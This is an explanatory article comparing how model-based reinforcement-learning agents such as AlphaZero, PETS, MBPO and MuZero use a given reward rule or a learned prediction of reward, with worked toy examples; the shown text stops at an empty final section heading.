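# How far MuZero, Dreamer and similar model-based agents keep reward external

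## What it means for reward to be external

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a number it receives at each step, called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to act in ways that bring more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a predictive model of its surroundings, so that it can compare the likely results of several actions before it takes one. MuZero, which plays Go and chess at superhuman level, works this way, and so do the agents of the Dreamer family.

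In principle, one part of an agent can predict what will happen while another determines what counts as good, and only the predicting part has to learn. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this division by giving the agent an objective module that training cannot alter, such as the fixed cost module in Yann LeCun's proposed architecture. Whether such a module would preserve the aims its designers chose depends partly on whether working agents keep the two parts separate. Many of them learn to predict reward with the same network that predicts the world.

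### A robot in a corridor

Take a small robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a charging point in cell 5. Its *state* is the cell it stands in. It has two *actions*, a step left and a step right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. The step that brings it onto the charging point earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the run; every other step earns 0. The rule that assigns these numbers is the *reward function*. (A larger relative of this robot appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. It collects empty cans in an office, earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.)

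A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor*, written γ. With γ = 0.9, the charging point is worth 1 to a robot one step away in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. These numbers make up the *value function*, which is the total discounted reward to expect from each state. The robot earns nothing for arriving in cell 3, but the cell's value is 0.9 because it leads to the charging point. A rule supplies the reward, whereas the agent has to estimate values from experience. Outside toy examples, the value function is a trained network, also called the critic. The *policy* is the part of the agent that proposes an action for each state. The best policy here is to go right in every cell.

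The *world model* is the learned part that predicts what follows from an action, for example, that a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. Definitions differ on whether it also predicts reward. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approximates how states follow one another and "optionally" the reward function, and notes that model-based reinforcement learning often counts a reward predictor as part of the definition. The part that predicts only the next state is the *dynamics model*. A real robot receives camera images instead of its cell number, and a network compresses each image into a short vector, the *latent state*, from which the rest of the agent makes its predictions.

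An agent can use a world model in two ways. One is *planning*, which happens at the moment of decision: the agent runs several action sequences through the model, scores each, and takes the first action of the best. A common score for a sequence of H steps is

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V(s_H)

where the r's are the rewards along the imagined path and V(s_H) is the value function's estimate for the state where the path stops. Suppose the robot stands in cell 1 and looks two steps ahead. Right-right ends in cell 3 and scores 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. Left-right ends in cell 2 and scores 0.81 × 0.81, about 0.656. The robot correctly goes right, and reward contributed nothing to either score. If it looks four steps ahead instead, the best path reaches the charging point, the reward term supplies the whole 0.729, and the value function supplies nothing.

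The other use is *imagination training*, which happens before the decision. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines it as follows: a learned dynamics model generates the sequences, a learned reward model scores them, and the agent does not query the real environment while it updates its policy. The corridor robot could sit on its charger overnight and improve its policy on thousands of imagined drives. By this definition, every score in those drives is a prediction of reward.

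### How one prediction error changes another

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the error between an output and the right answer, then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step against the gradient: new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

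A network that predicts several things usually uses most of its weights for all of them. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a shared encoder turns the input x into a hidden representation h, and a separate head for each task turns h into that task's prediction. Each head has its own weights, but its error also sends a gradient back into the encoder, whose output all the other heads use.

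In a minimal example, the input x is 1 when the robot stands on the charging point, and a single shared weight w = 0.5 produces the latent state h = w × x = 0.5. A position head multiplies h by 2 and correctly outputs 1.0, the far end of the corridor. A reward head multiplies h by 1 and outputs 0.5, but the true reward is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, the reward head's gradient on w is (0.5 − 1) × 1 × 1 = −0.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.55. The position head now outputs 1.1, which places the robot a tenth of a corridor beyond the end wall, even though neither the robot's position nor the position head's own weight has changed.

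A *stop-gradient* instruction blocks this. The reward head takes h as input, but its error does not propagate back to w. On the same step, the reward head's multiplier still changes from 1 to 1.025, while w stays at 0.5.

Further training would repair the damage in this toy example, since both heads are exactly right when w = 0.5 and the reward multiplier is 2. Larger networks do not always have such a solution. The usual method updates the network along the average of all the tasks' gradients. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that this can worsen a task whose own gradient points in a different direction. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) describes the case where one task's gradient dominates the update at another's expense. Two tasks can also help each other. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation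 in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) interprets gradients in similar directions as a sign that the tasks draw on shared mechanisms, gradients in opposite directions as a sign that they compete, and gradients at right angles as a sign that they are independent.

For reward and world prediction, the effect is large enough to see in behaviour. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a Dreamer agent whose observation head and reward head share a latent state. The observation error sums over every pixel of an image while the reward is one number, so the reward error was about a hundred times smaller and had little influence on the shared weights. Multiplying it by 10 or 100 let the agent learn three simulated robot-arm tasks from considerably less experience. They also trained agents on one fixed set of recordings of an arm pulling a lever. With the default weighting, the model predicted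 that the lever moved with the arm when it had not. With the reward error multiplied by 100, the model correctly predicted that the lever stayed still. The recordings were the same both times, so the weight on reward had changed what the model represented about the lever. Designers therefore often let reward shape the world model deliberately, because it improves the agent's performance. However, an agent trained without the observation error did worse and varied more from run to run.

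### Outside of what?

By the textbook's convention, reward is by definition external in every reinforcement-learning agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent. This includes motors and sensors, and also the computation of reward, which must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" because it defines the agent's task. Reward is external even if the agent knows exactly how it is computed, and it can be computed inside the robot's body. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, treats the agent as one component of an animal or robot, with the source of the reward signal elsewhere in the same nervous system. The learned estimate of future reward is part of the agent.

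This convention specifies who sets the task, but not which number the agent uses when it plans. An agent whose reward is external in the textbook's sense may still choose every action using a number that its own network produced.

An external reward can also be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the reward function as a detector that computes a signal from sensor readings, and notes that some authors treat this signal as limited or even distorted information about the goals people really have. The corridor robot's reward program might check whether current flows through the charging contacts, while its owner wants a charged battery. If the battery is too worn to hold a charge, the program is still external, but it also still returns 1 for every docking.

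### Five questions

The remaining senses of the word come apart under five questions, which apply to any model-based agent:

1. Who computes the reward on real steps?
2. When the agent plans or imagines, does it consult that rule or a learned prediction of it?
3. Does the error in predicting reward change the weights that represent the world?
4. How much of the score comes from a learned value function?
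5. Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest?

The corridor robot could be built in two ways. Both versions have a fixed program that reads the current in the charging contacts and returns 1 or 0. In the *program robot*, the world model predicts the sensor readings that would follow an action, and the planner runs the same program on the predicted readings. In the *predictor robot*, a reward head learns to predict the program's output from the latent state, and the planner uses the head's predictions. After good training, the two robots would drive identically in this corridor.

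The answer to Question 1 is the same for all these agents, because a fixed program computes the reward on every real step. In other agents, a human judge or a trained classifier provides the reward, and how external it is depends largely on whether training can change the judge.

The two robots differ on question 2, where the program robot uses the rule and the predictor robot uses a prediction. The program robot's world model has to produce sensor readings, because its program can't read latent vectors. The predictor robot needs only one number per imagined step, which is a large part of the appeal of reward heads.

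Consulting the true reward rule does not guarantee good planning either. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) built a simple shooting game in which a bullseye earns 20 and any other hit earns 10. His dynamics model predicted each pixel from a small patch of the screen around it. The patch was too small to include a bullet just below a target, so the model predicted garbled targets that can never appear in the real game. A reward function that is right on every real screen may give a garbled one any value, and Talvitie found that planning with such a "perfect" function could fail catastrophically. Under smoothness assumptions, Timor and colleagues bound the gap between the return a model predicts for a policy and the return the policy actually earns by the sum of a reward term and a dynamics term. A reward error of at most ε per step adds no more than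 ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε at γ = 0.9. The program robot has no reward term, but it keeps the dynamics term, which grows with how sharply reward changes between neighbouring states.

For question 3, the program robot's answer is no, since it makes no separate prediction of reward. Its model does learn to predict the contact current, which in this corridor is nearly the same thing, but only as one sensor reading among many. The predictor robot's answer depends on whether its designer put in a stop-gradient, and current research includes both designs. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, added a reward head to a world model already trained without reward, and let the head's gradients flow back through the dynamics model. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, blocked such gradients during the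 first phase of training, in which curiosity and similar drives determined the actions and a detached predictor learned the task reward. Even with a stop-gradient, whatever reward drives the robot still affects the world model, because it determines where the robot goes and so which experience the model learns from. For example, a robot that always heads for its charger learns little about cell 1.

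The answer to question 4 is the same for both versions and depends on the length of the lookahead. With a two-step lookahead from cell 1, both robots choose entirely by the value function, but with a four-step lookahead, the value function adds nothing to the winning score. An agent can therefore have a fixed reward program, consult it on every imagined step, and still base its decision on a learned number. That number is an estimate learned from past rewards, and it can be wrong or out of date.

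The value function goes out of date as soon as the owner changes the task. Suppose the new task is to park in cell 1. The owner of the program robot replaces the reward program, and a planner that looks far enough ahead switches to the new task at once. A planner that looks only two steps ahead still relies on the old values. From cell 4, moving left twice scores about 0.656 by those values, while stepping away and back scores 0.81, so the robot hovers beside the charger. The answer to question 5 is yes for the reward and the dynamics model, and no for the value function and any trained policy. The predictor robot also needs a new reward head, trained on examples of the new reward. If the old reward shaped its latent state, that state may lack information the new head needs.

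Zidan and colleagues list reuse as an advantage of world models, because a learned model can in principle be paired with new rewards without relearning the dynamics. In practice, more than the reward changes. After the curiosity phase, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but reset the policy, the value function and the reward predictor. They trained the reset parts for 5,000 updates with the world model frozen, then unfroze it and let gradients from the new reward update it too.

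They also measured how well an agent performs before it has collected any experience aimed at the task and before task reward has influenced its world model. On simulated bodies with joint sensors, many of the curiosity-type methods matched an agent trained on the task reward throughout. In Craftax, a Minecraft-like game that the agent plays from images, the best method reached 51% of such an agent's performance. The shortfall may arise because the curious agents gathered different experience or because no reward gradient had shaped their latent states, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

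## AlphaZero and PETS, planners given the reward rule

AlphaZero and PETS are well-known planners that resemble the program robot, because their designers gave them the reward rule itself and they apply it to imagined situations. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it also has an exact simulator of its world. PETS, from the University of California, Berkeley, controls simulated robots and has to learn how its world changes.

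### One AlphaZero search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the full rules of each game as an ordinary program. During a search, this program works out the position that follows each move, detects when a game is over, and scores finished games as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A separate neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the final result.

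AlphaZero chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one line of play at a time. Each of these simulations has three steps:

1. From the current position, the search follows moves that combine a high probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. The rules program supplies each new position.
2. The line stops at a position that is not yet in the tree. If the game is over there, the score comes from the rules program. Otherwise, it is the network's value.
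3. The search adds this score to the running average of every move on the line, counted from the side of the player who made the move.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, then picked a move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. In matches, it played the most visited move.

A move's average can therefore mix the network's estimates with scores from the rules program. Suppose ten simulations have passed through a certain knight move. Nine stopped at unfinished positions that the network valued at 0.1 each, and one ended in checkmate, which the rules program scored as 1. The average is (9 × 0.1 + 1)/10 = 0.19, nearly double the 0.1 it would be without the checkmate.

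For most of a game, the rules supply far less than that. The first sample game that Silver and colleagues print, a win against the chess program Stockfish, lasted 67 moves. From an opening position, 800 simulations will rarely reach the end of such a game, so the network supplies nearly every score. AlphaZero therefore chooses its opening moves almost entirely by comparing learned estimates of winning, even though the definition of winning is external.

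Older chess programs relied more on human scoring rules. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored unfinished positions using handcrafted features such as material and king safety, with weights that people had set partly by hand. AlphaZero used none of these, and people specified only how to score finished games. It played better than Stockfish, losing none of their 100 games.

AlphaZero's learned value stays tied to the reward rule. After each game of self-play, the rules program scores the final position, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and the values the network gave during the game. Training for chess used 44 million games. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas Stockfish's search passes the largest error up to the final decision. However, averaging does not remove an error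 that all the positions share.

Changing the reward rule shows how much of the aim the network has learned. Suppose the designers want a program that tries to lose, so they reverse the signs in the rules program. In the example, the checkmate now scores −1, but the network still values the nine unfinished positions at 0.1, so the knight move's average falls only to −0.01. If the network's values had also reversed, the average would be −0.19. As with the corridor robot, the learned parts would need retraining. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of the three games.

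The external reward rule also differs slightly from the rules of chess. To keep training games from running too long, Silver and colleagues declared any chess or shogi game a draw once it passed a maximum length. The designers chose this cutoff, but it is written in a program that anyone can read and change.

### PETS and its ensemble

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) does not use a learned value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) tested it on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole hinged to a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah. The state is a short list of physical quantities such as positions, angles and speeds, with 4 numbers for the cart and pole and 17 for the half-cheetah.

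The dynamics model is an ensemble of five networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the recorded steps, so their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. Each network predicts a range of possible next states, which lets it represent noise in the system.

To choose an action, PETS samples many candidate action sequences. For each candidate it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward step by step using predictions from the ensemble. It then applies the reward function r to every predicted state and action:

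score = Σ_τ (1/20) Σ_p r(s_τ^p, a_τ)

where s_τ^p is the predicted state of particle p at step τ. PETS next samples new candidates that resemble the best-scoring ones, and repeats this for several rounds. This procedure is the cross-entropy method. In one test of it, Chua and colleagues used five rounds of 500 candidates. PETS carries out only the first action of the winning sequence and then plans again from the state it actually reaches.

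The published algorithm confirms that PETS does not learn r. Each record it stores contains a state, an action and the next state, but no reward, so it could not learn to predict reward from its data. Pineda, Amos and colleagues (2021) rebuilt PETS in *MBRL-Lib*, a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, and also report that the original code uses "a given reward function".

This makes PETS the purest case of the program robot. Its score has no value term, so a new reward function takes effect at the next decision, with no values left over from the old one. Chua and colleagues say the dynamics model should carry over to new tasks in the same environment because it is "reward-independent", although their experiments measured learning on one task at a time. On the half-cheetah task, PETS reached performance similar to that of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method without a world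 model, with an eighth as much experience.

Without a value function, PETS can't account for rewards beyond its planning horizon. If the corridor robot used PETS to plan two steps ahead from cell 1, it would score every sequence 0 and have no basis for choosing to go right. PETS therefore suits tasks in which the reward changes at every step and guides the agent towards the goal.

### A correct rule and a wrong prediction

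PyTorchRL's *Reward Functions*, part of the documentation of another software library, includes a rule of this kind for the cart and pole:

reward = cos θ − 0.01x²

Here θ is the pole's angle from upright and x is the cart's distance from the centre. The reward is 1 when the pole is upright and the cart is at the centre, and it falls as the pole tilts or the cart moves away from the centre.

Suppose the planner compares a hard push with a gentle one, looking only at the state each leads to. The model predicts that the hard push will leave the pole upright with the cart at x = 1, which scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. It predicts that the gentle push will leave the pole at 30° with the cart at the centre, which scores 0.87. The planner therefore chooses the hard push, but this actually leaves the pole at 60°, and the robot earns 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. The reward rule scored both predicted states correctly,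 but the model's prediction for the hard push was wrong. Unlike Talvitie's garbled targets, an upright pole is an ordinary state, so a check for impossible states would not catch this error.

An ensemble can outweigh one network's mistake. If one network predicts an upright pole after the hard push and the other four predict 60°, the average score is (0.99 + 4 × 0.49)/5 = 0.59, and the planner correctly prefers the gentle push. If all five networks make the same mistake, the ensemble doesn't help. In Chua and colleagues' comparison, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart and pole, and a single network that predicted one definite next state did worst. The planner had the reward rule in every case, so the differences came from how the models handled the dynamics.

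Errors like the one in the example are more common among chosen actions than among predictions in general, because a sequence can score highest among several hundred candidates either by being good or because the model is wrong about it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that optimisation will "naturally exploit" such inaccuracies, and *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, describes this as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. Keeping the reward rule fixed does not prevent this.

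Planning can fail even with exact dynamics. Pineda and colleagues ran a cross-entropy planner on the half-cheetah simulator itself instead of a learned model. The planner had collected a reward of about 20,216 when the simulator crashed with a numerical overflow after 679 steps.

### MBPO and the move to learned reward

A year after PETS, a group at the same university published MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which uses PETS's ensemble method but learns the reward. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) assume that the reward function "has unknown form". Each network in their ensemble predicts the next state and the reward together as a single probability distribution. One training objective covers both, so errors in predicting the reward change the same weights that predict the next state. For a state of 17 numbers, the reward is one of 18 outputs, a much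 larger share than in the Dreamer agent that Ma and colleagues studied.

MBPO also uses its model for imagination training instead of planning. It starts from states the agent has visited, imagines a few steps from each, and trains a policy and a value function on the results. The simulator's reward therefore affects the agent's behaviour through three learned parts: the reward prediction, the value function and the policy.

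In these experiments the extra learned parts did no visible harm. On the hopper, a one-legged jumping figure, Janner and colleagues found that the returns the model predicted for a policy closely tracked those the policy earned. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate reward. They credit the use of short imagined sequences, which leave less room for errors to build up. On the ant, a four-legged figure and one of the tasks PETS had trouble with, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million.

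One part of the task, the rule for when a run ends, stayed outside the network. The *mbpo readme* tells users to write this rule, called a termination function, for each new environment. Since a run earns no more reward after it ends, the rule helps determine what the agent is trained to do.

Researchers learned the reward here partly to make comparisons between methods fair. Janner and colleagues call access to the reward function "privileged information", which MBPO doesn't use. Pineda and colleagues likewise found that the given reward in the original PETS made it confusing to compare with other methods, so they used learned rewards in their own version, which did consistently worse than MBPO on the half-cheetah. Restoring the original's given reward and handcrafted inputs improved the results, though not to the level of the original code. They restored both together, so we can't tell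 from this experiment how much the given reward contributed.

In MBRL-Lib, a single setting determines whether the user builds a program robot or a predictor robot. According to the library's documentation, Facebook Research's *General utilities package*, switching on "learned_rewards" adds one output to the dynamics network. With the setting off, the user can name a hand-written reward function for the planner to apply to predicted states. The library always requires a termination function, as MBPO does. *Bellman* (2021), a similar toolkit, keeps transitions, reward and termination as separate components, but at its release only the transition component came in trainable versions. Among recent textbooks, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) assumes a known reward function when it presents model-based algorithms, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a model-based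 agent may learn a reward model.

### When a given rule is possible

A planner can use a given reward rule only if the designer can compute the reward from the variables the model predicts. Chess meets this condition because the simulator produces the exact board. The cart-pole task meets it because the state includes both the angle and the position.

Small changes to the state can break the reward rule. The half-cheetah earns reward for moving forward, but Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation of a widely used version of the task, describes an option to leave the horizontal position out of the agent's observations. A model trained on those observations doesn't predict the position, so a rule that measures progress by the change in position can't be computed. The designer would have to put the position back or rewrite the rule to use a predicted speed.

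Some environments are designed to make the reward rule easy to reuse. The robot-arm tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) include a function that computes the reward from the goal the robot achieved, the goal it was supposed to achieve and any extra information. A user can substitute a different goal and recompute the reward for a past step. But the extra information may include details of the simulator's internal state, in which case a planner would need a model that also predicts those details to apply the function to imagined steps.

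The condition is much harder to meet with images. If the model predicts video frames, the rule for the cart and pole can't be applied until another program estimates θ and x from each frame. That program is usually a trained network, so there is again a learned component between the rule and the model's predictions. Some robot planners avoid this by scoring how close a predicted frame is to a picture of the goal.

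The same problem is worse with latent states. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) separates models that predict the next observation, like MBPO's, from models that predict learned features of it. Those features have no names, and no single feature is guaranteed to represent the angle of the pole. A designer can train a decoder to turn them back into named quantities and apply the reward rule to its output, but the decoder's mistakes then carry over into the reward. It takes less work to train a reward head that takes the latent state as input. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, does this instead of using the rules program.

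## MuZero, where reward, value and policy are learned together

MuZero has to learn what AlphaZero gets from a rules program during a search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, designed it for problems where the planner has no exact simulator. They tested it on the three board games and 57 Atari games. It matched AlphaZero at the board games. On 42 of the 57 Atari games, it outscored R2D2, the strongest earlier Atari agent, which has no world model.

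Every reward that MuZero receives comes from the real game. Once a search begins, though, the game supplies only the list of legal moves in the current position. The network produces every imagined reward and every estimate of who is winning.

### Three functions

MuZero's network has three parts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write as functions:

- The *representation function*, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns recent observations into a latent state. In Atari, it takes in the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them, and outputs a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each square.
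- The *dynamics function*, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k), takes in a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction function*, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k), takes in a latent state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The superscript k counts imagined steps. The same function outputs both the reward and the next state, so MuZero is already close to the predictor robot.

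### Training on real rewards

MuZero plays games, choosing each move by search, and stores the observations, actions, rewards and search results. Training picks a position from a stored game and encodes it with h. It then applies g five times in a row, using the five actions the agent really took next. The network gets no new observations along the way, so even the fifth prediction depends only on the starting position and the actions. At each step, training adds up three errors:

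loss at step k = reward error(u, r^k) + value error(z, v^k) + policy error(π, p^k)

Here u is the reward the game actually gave, and π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The value target z differs between domains. In board games, it is the final result, as in AlphaZero. In Atari, it combines ten real rewards with an estimate of everything that comes later:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ⁹u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰ν_(t+10)

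where γ is 0.997 and ν is the value that the search found ten steps later.

The reward output therefore trains only on external reward, but the value output in Atari also trains on rewards that MuZero predicted. Its target includes ν, an average over imagined action sequences that includes those predicted rewards. Discounting over ten steps leaves ν with 97% of its weight (0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.970).

The gradients of the reward, value and policy errors flow back through every use of g and into h, without any stop-gradient. Schrittwieser and colleagues halve the gradient each time it enters g and divide the errors by five, but only to keep the gradient's size steady across steps. Nothing else trains the latent state. MuZero does not predict images, so it has no image error to compete with these three, unlike the Dreamer agent that Ma and colleagues studied.

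### Points in Atari, results in board games

Atari rewards vary widely in size from game to game. Instead of a single number, MuZero outputs a probability for each of 601 bins, one for every whole number from −300 to 300. It first compresses each reward x using the formula

sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

and then splits the result between the two nearest bins. A reward of 100 becomes 9.15, so the training target puts a weight of 0.85 on bin 9 and 0.15 on bin 10. To use a prediction in a search, MuZero averages the bins by their probabilities and reverses the compression. The value output works the same way.

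Go, chess and shogi give no points before the end, and for these games Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward error out of the loss. The result of the game reaches the network only through the value target. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero gives finished positions no special treatment, so its search can continue past checkmate and always uses the network's value estimate. Training treats a finished position as one that leads only to itself, so the value should stay the same however far the search runs past the end.

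In the earlier knight-move example, the value of the checkmate would then be an estimate too. If the network estimates it at 0.6 instead of 1, the move's average falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and no rule corrects the estimate during the search.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately a trained model predicts values past the end of a game. They used Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and continued the model for 100 imagined steps past the end of 500 games. The values stayed accurate for about 10 of those steps, which covers most of what a search would need. In one search tree they examined, White completes a row after Black has already won, and the value still favours Black.

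A network can only learn a rule if its input includes what the rule depends on. Some draws in chess depend on what happened many moves earlier, so Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 positions as input. For Go and shogi, they gave it the last 8, as in AlphaZero.

### One estimate, worked by hand

A MuZero simulation works like one of AlphaZero's, except that g supplies the new state and its reward. It scores a line as the corridor robot's planner did, by adding the discounted value of the final state to the discounted rewards along the way. Take an Atari line of two actions, with predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and a value of 10 for the state it reaches:

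score = 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 10 = 0.997 + 9.940 = 10.937

About 91% of this estimate comes from the learned value and the rest from the predicted reward. None of it comes from the game.

Suppose the second action would actually earn 0. With the same final value, the correct estimate is 9.940, so the search overrates the line by almost a point. Another line, with no rewards and a final value of 10.2, scores 10.139 and is the better choice, but the search ranks the first line higher.

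Running more simulations does not average this error away, because every line through the step includes the same false point. MuZero predicts the reward for each imagined step once, when it adds the step to the tree, and reuses that prediction whenever a later simulation passes through. It also rescales the averages in the tree to lie between 0 and 1 before comparing them, because Atari scores have no fixed range. An error that makes up less than a tenth of an estimate can therefore cause most of the difference between two actions.

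Training corrects the prediction only after MuZero has played the line. The game returns 0, and later training moves the prediction towards 0. However, training corrects predicted rewards only for actions that the agent takes. If the model wrongly predicts a low reward for an action, the agent may avoid it and never discover the error. MuZero reduces this risk during training by sampling moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, instead of always playing the most-visited move.

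The large share of learned value in this example isn't unusual. In a game that gives the same reward at every step, a line of d steps gets 1 − 0.997^d of its score from predicted rewards. This share is 1.5% at five steps and doesn't reach half until 231 steps. But even a small share from predicted rewards can decide between two actions with similar values, as it does here.

### Value equivalence

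MuZero's latent state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. It doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. This follows the principle of *value equivalence*, by which a model is good enough for planning if it leads to the same values as the real environment.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formal definition, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value by looking one step ahead:

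updated value of s = average of [ r + γv(s′) ]

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, v is some function that assigns values to states, and the average runs over the actions a policy might choose and their possible results. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if its update equals the real one for every policy and every v in those sets. Longer versions of the definition look k steps ahead.

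For example, if the robot's corridor had two side rooms opening off cell 3, each would be one step further from the charger than cell 3, and so worth 0.81. A model that always confused the two rooms would still predict the correct reward and value for every route to the charger, so it would be value equivalent for the charging task. If the owner then wanted the robot to wait in the left-hand room, the model would fail at that task, even though the building had not changed.

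The reward therefore determines which mistakes a value-equivalent model is allowed to make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the model has to match more policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. When there are few to match, a small model can be enough even if it is wrong about much of the world. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cites MuZero to show that a model can succeed at control after discarding the details of what it observes.

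This causes difficulty when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns nothing, and MuZero's final score was 0, while R2D2 averaged about 2,060. Poor exploration alone could explain MuZero's score, but an agent that never receives a reward also has only zeros as targets for reward and value, so training has very little to build a latent state from. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* notes that several successors of MuZero add another error term, usually for predicting the next latent state. This helps when rewards are sparse because the model can learn how the world changes before its value estimates are accurate.

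Under some conditions, predicting reward is enough to recover the whole state. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a classic control problem in which the state changes linearly, with random noise, and the cost grows with the square of the state. They proved that a method much like MuZero's, which learns its latent state by predicting future costs, finds a near-optimal controller from a limited amount of data.

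Tian and colleagues' proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. If the corridor has a lamp that never affects charging, this assumption fails, and predicting costs will not recover the lamp's state. They also found a weakness in learning the dynamics from one-step predictions. The states (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same squared length, 25, and so can have the same cost. Cost alone therefore can't determine the directions of the latent coordinates, and the model may use different directions at successive steps. They suggest predicting several steps ahead, as MuZero does, or adding a procedure that aligns the coordinates.

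### How accurate the learned model is

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's training produces a value-equivalent model. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicted with the sum from the real environment. This measure doesn't use the value function, so it directly tests the predicted rewards and the latent states used to predict them.

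For the agent's own policy, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew with length, up to the five or ten steps used in training. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

They also used models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Such errors limit planning, because finding a better policy requires accurate predictions for policies the agent has not tried yet. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

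In another experiment, He and colleagues let predicted reward alone determine the score. They replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model and stopped the learned policy from influencing which moves the search explored. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the real simulator.

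With the policy's influence restored, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the real simulator did. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy alone. In Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller on action sequences explored with the policy's guidance than on those explored without it, because the policy favours actions the agent usually takes, which are the ones the model has trained on. This may be why the policy helps. MuZero's policy narrows the search, as AlphaZero's does, but it also steers the search away from imagined rewards that are likely to be wrong.

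Guei and colleagues examined MuZero's latent states by training agents on two board games and three Atari games, each with an added decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. The decoded boards stayed accurate for a small number of imagined steps but had blurred by about the twentieth. The decoded Atari screens were less accurate, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout could disappear. In Pong, the errors in predicted reward spiked regularly because the model predicted points at the wrong step. EfficientZero, a later variant, changes the reward prediction to address this timing problem. These agents' latent states were also trained to reduce the decoder's error, so an ordinary MuZero may keep even less of the screen.

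These errors did not hurt play at ordinary search sizes. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly found that MuZero's play in Go improved with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training, while its Atari scores levelled off at around 100 simulations.

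### Where planning helps

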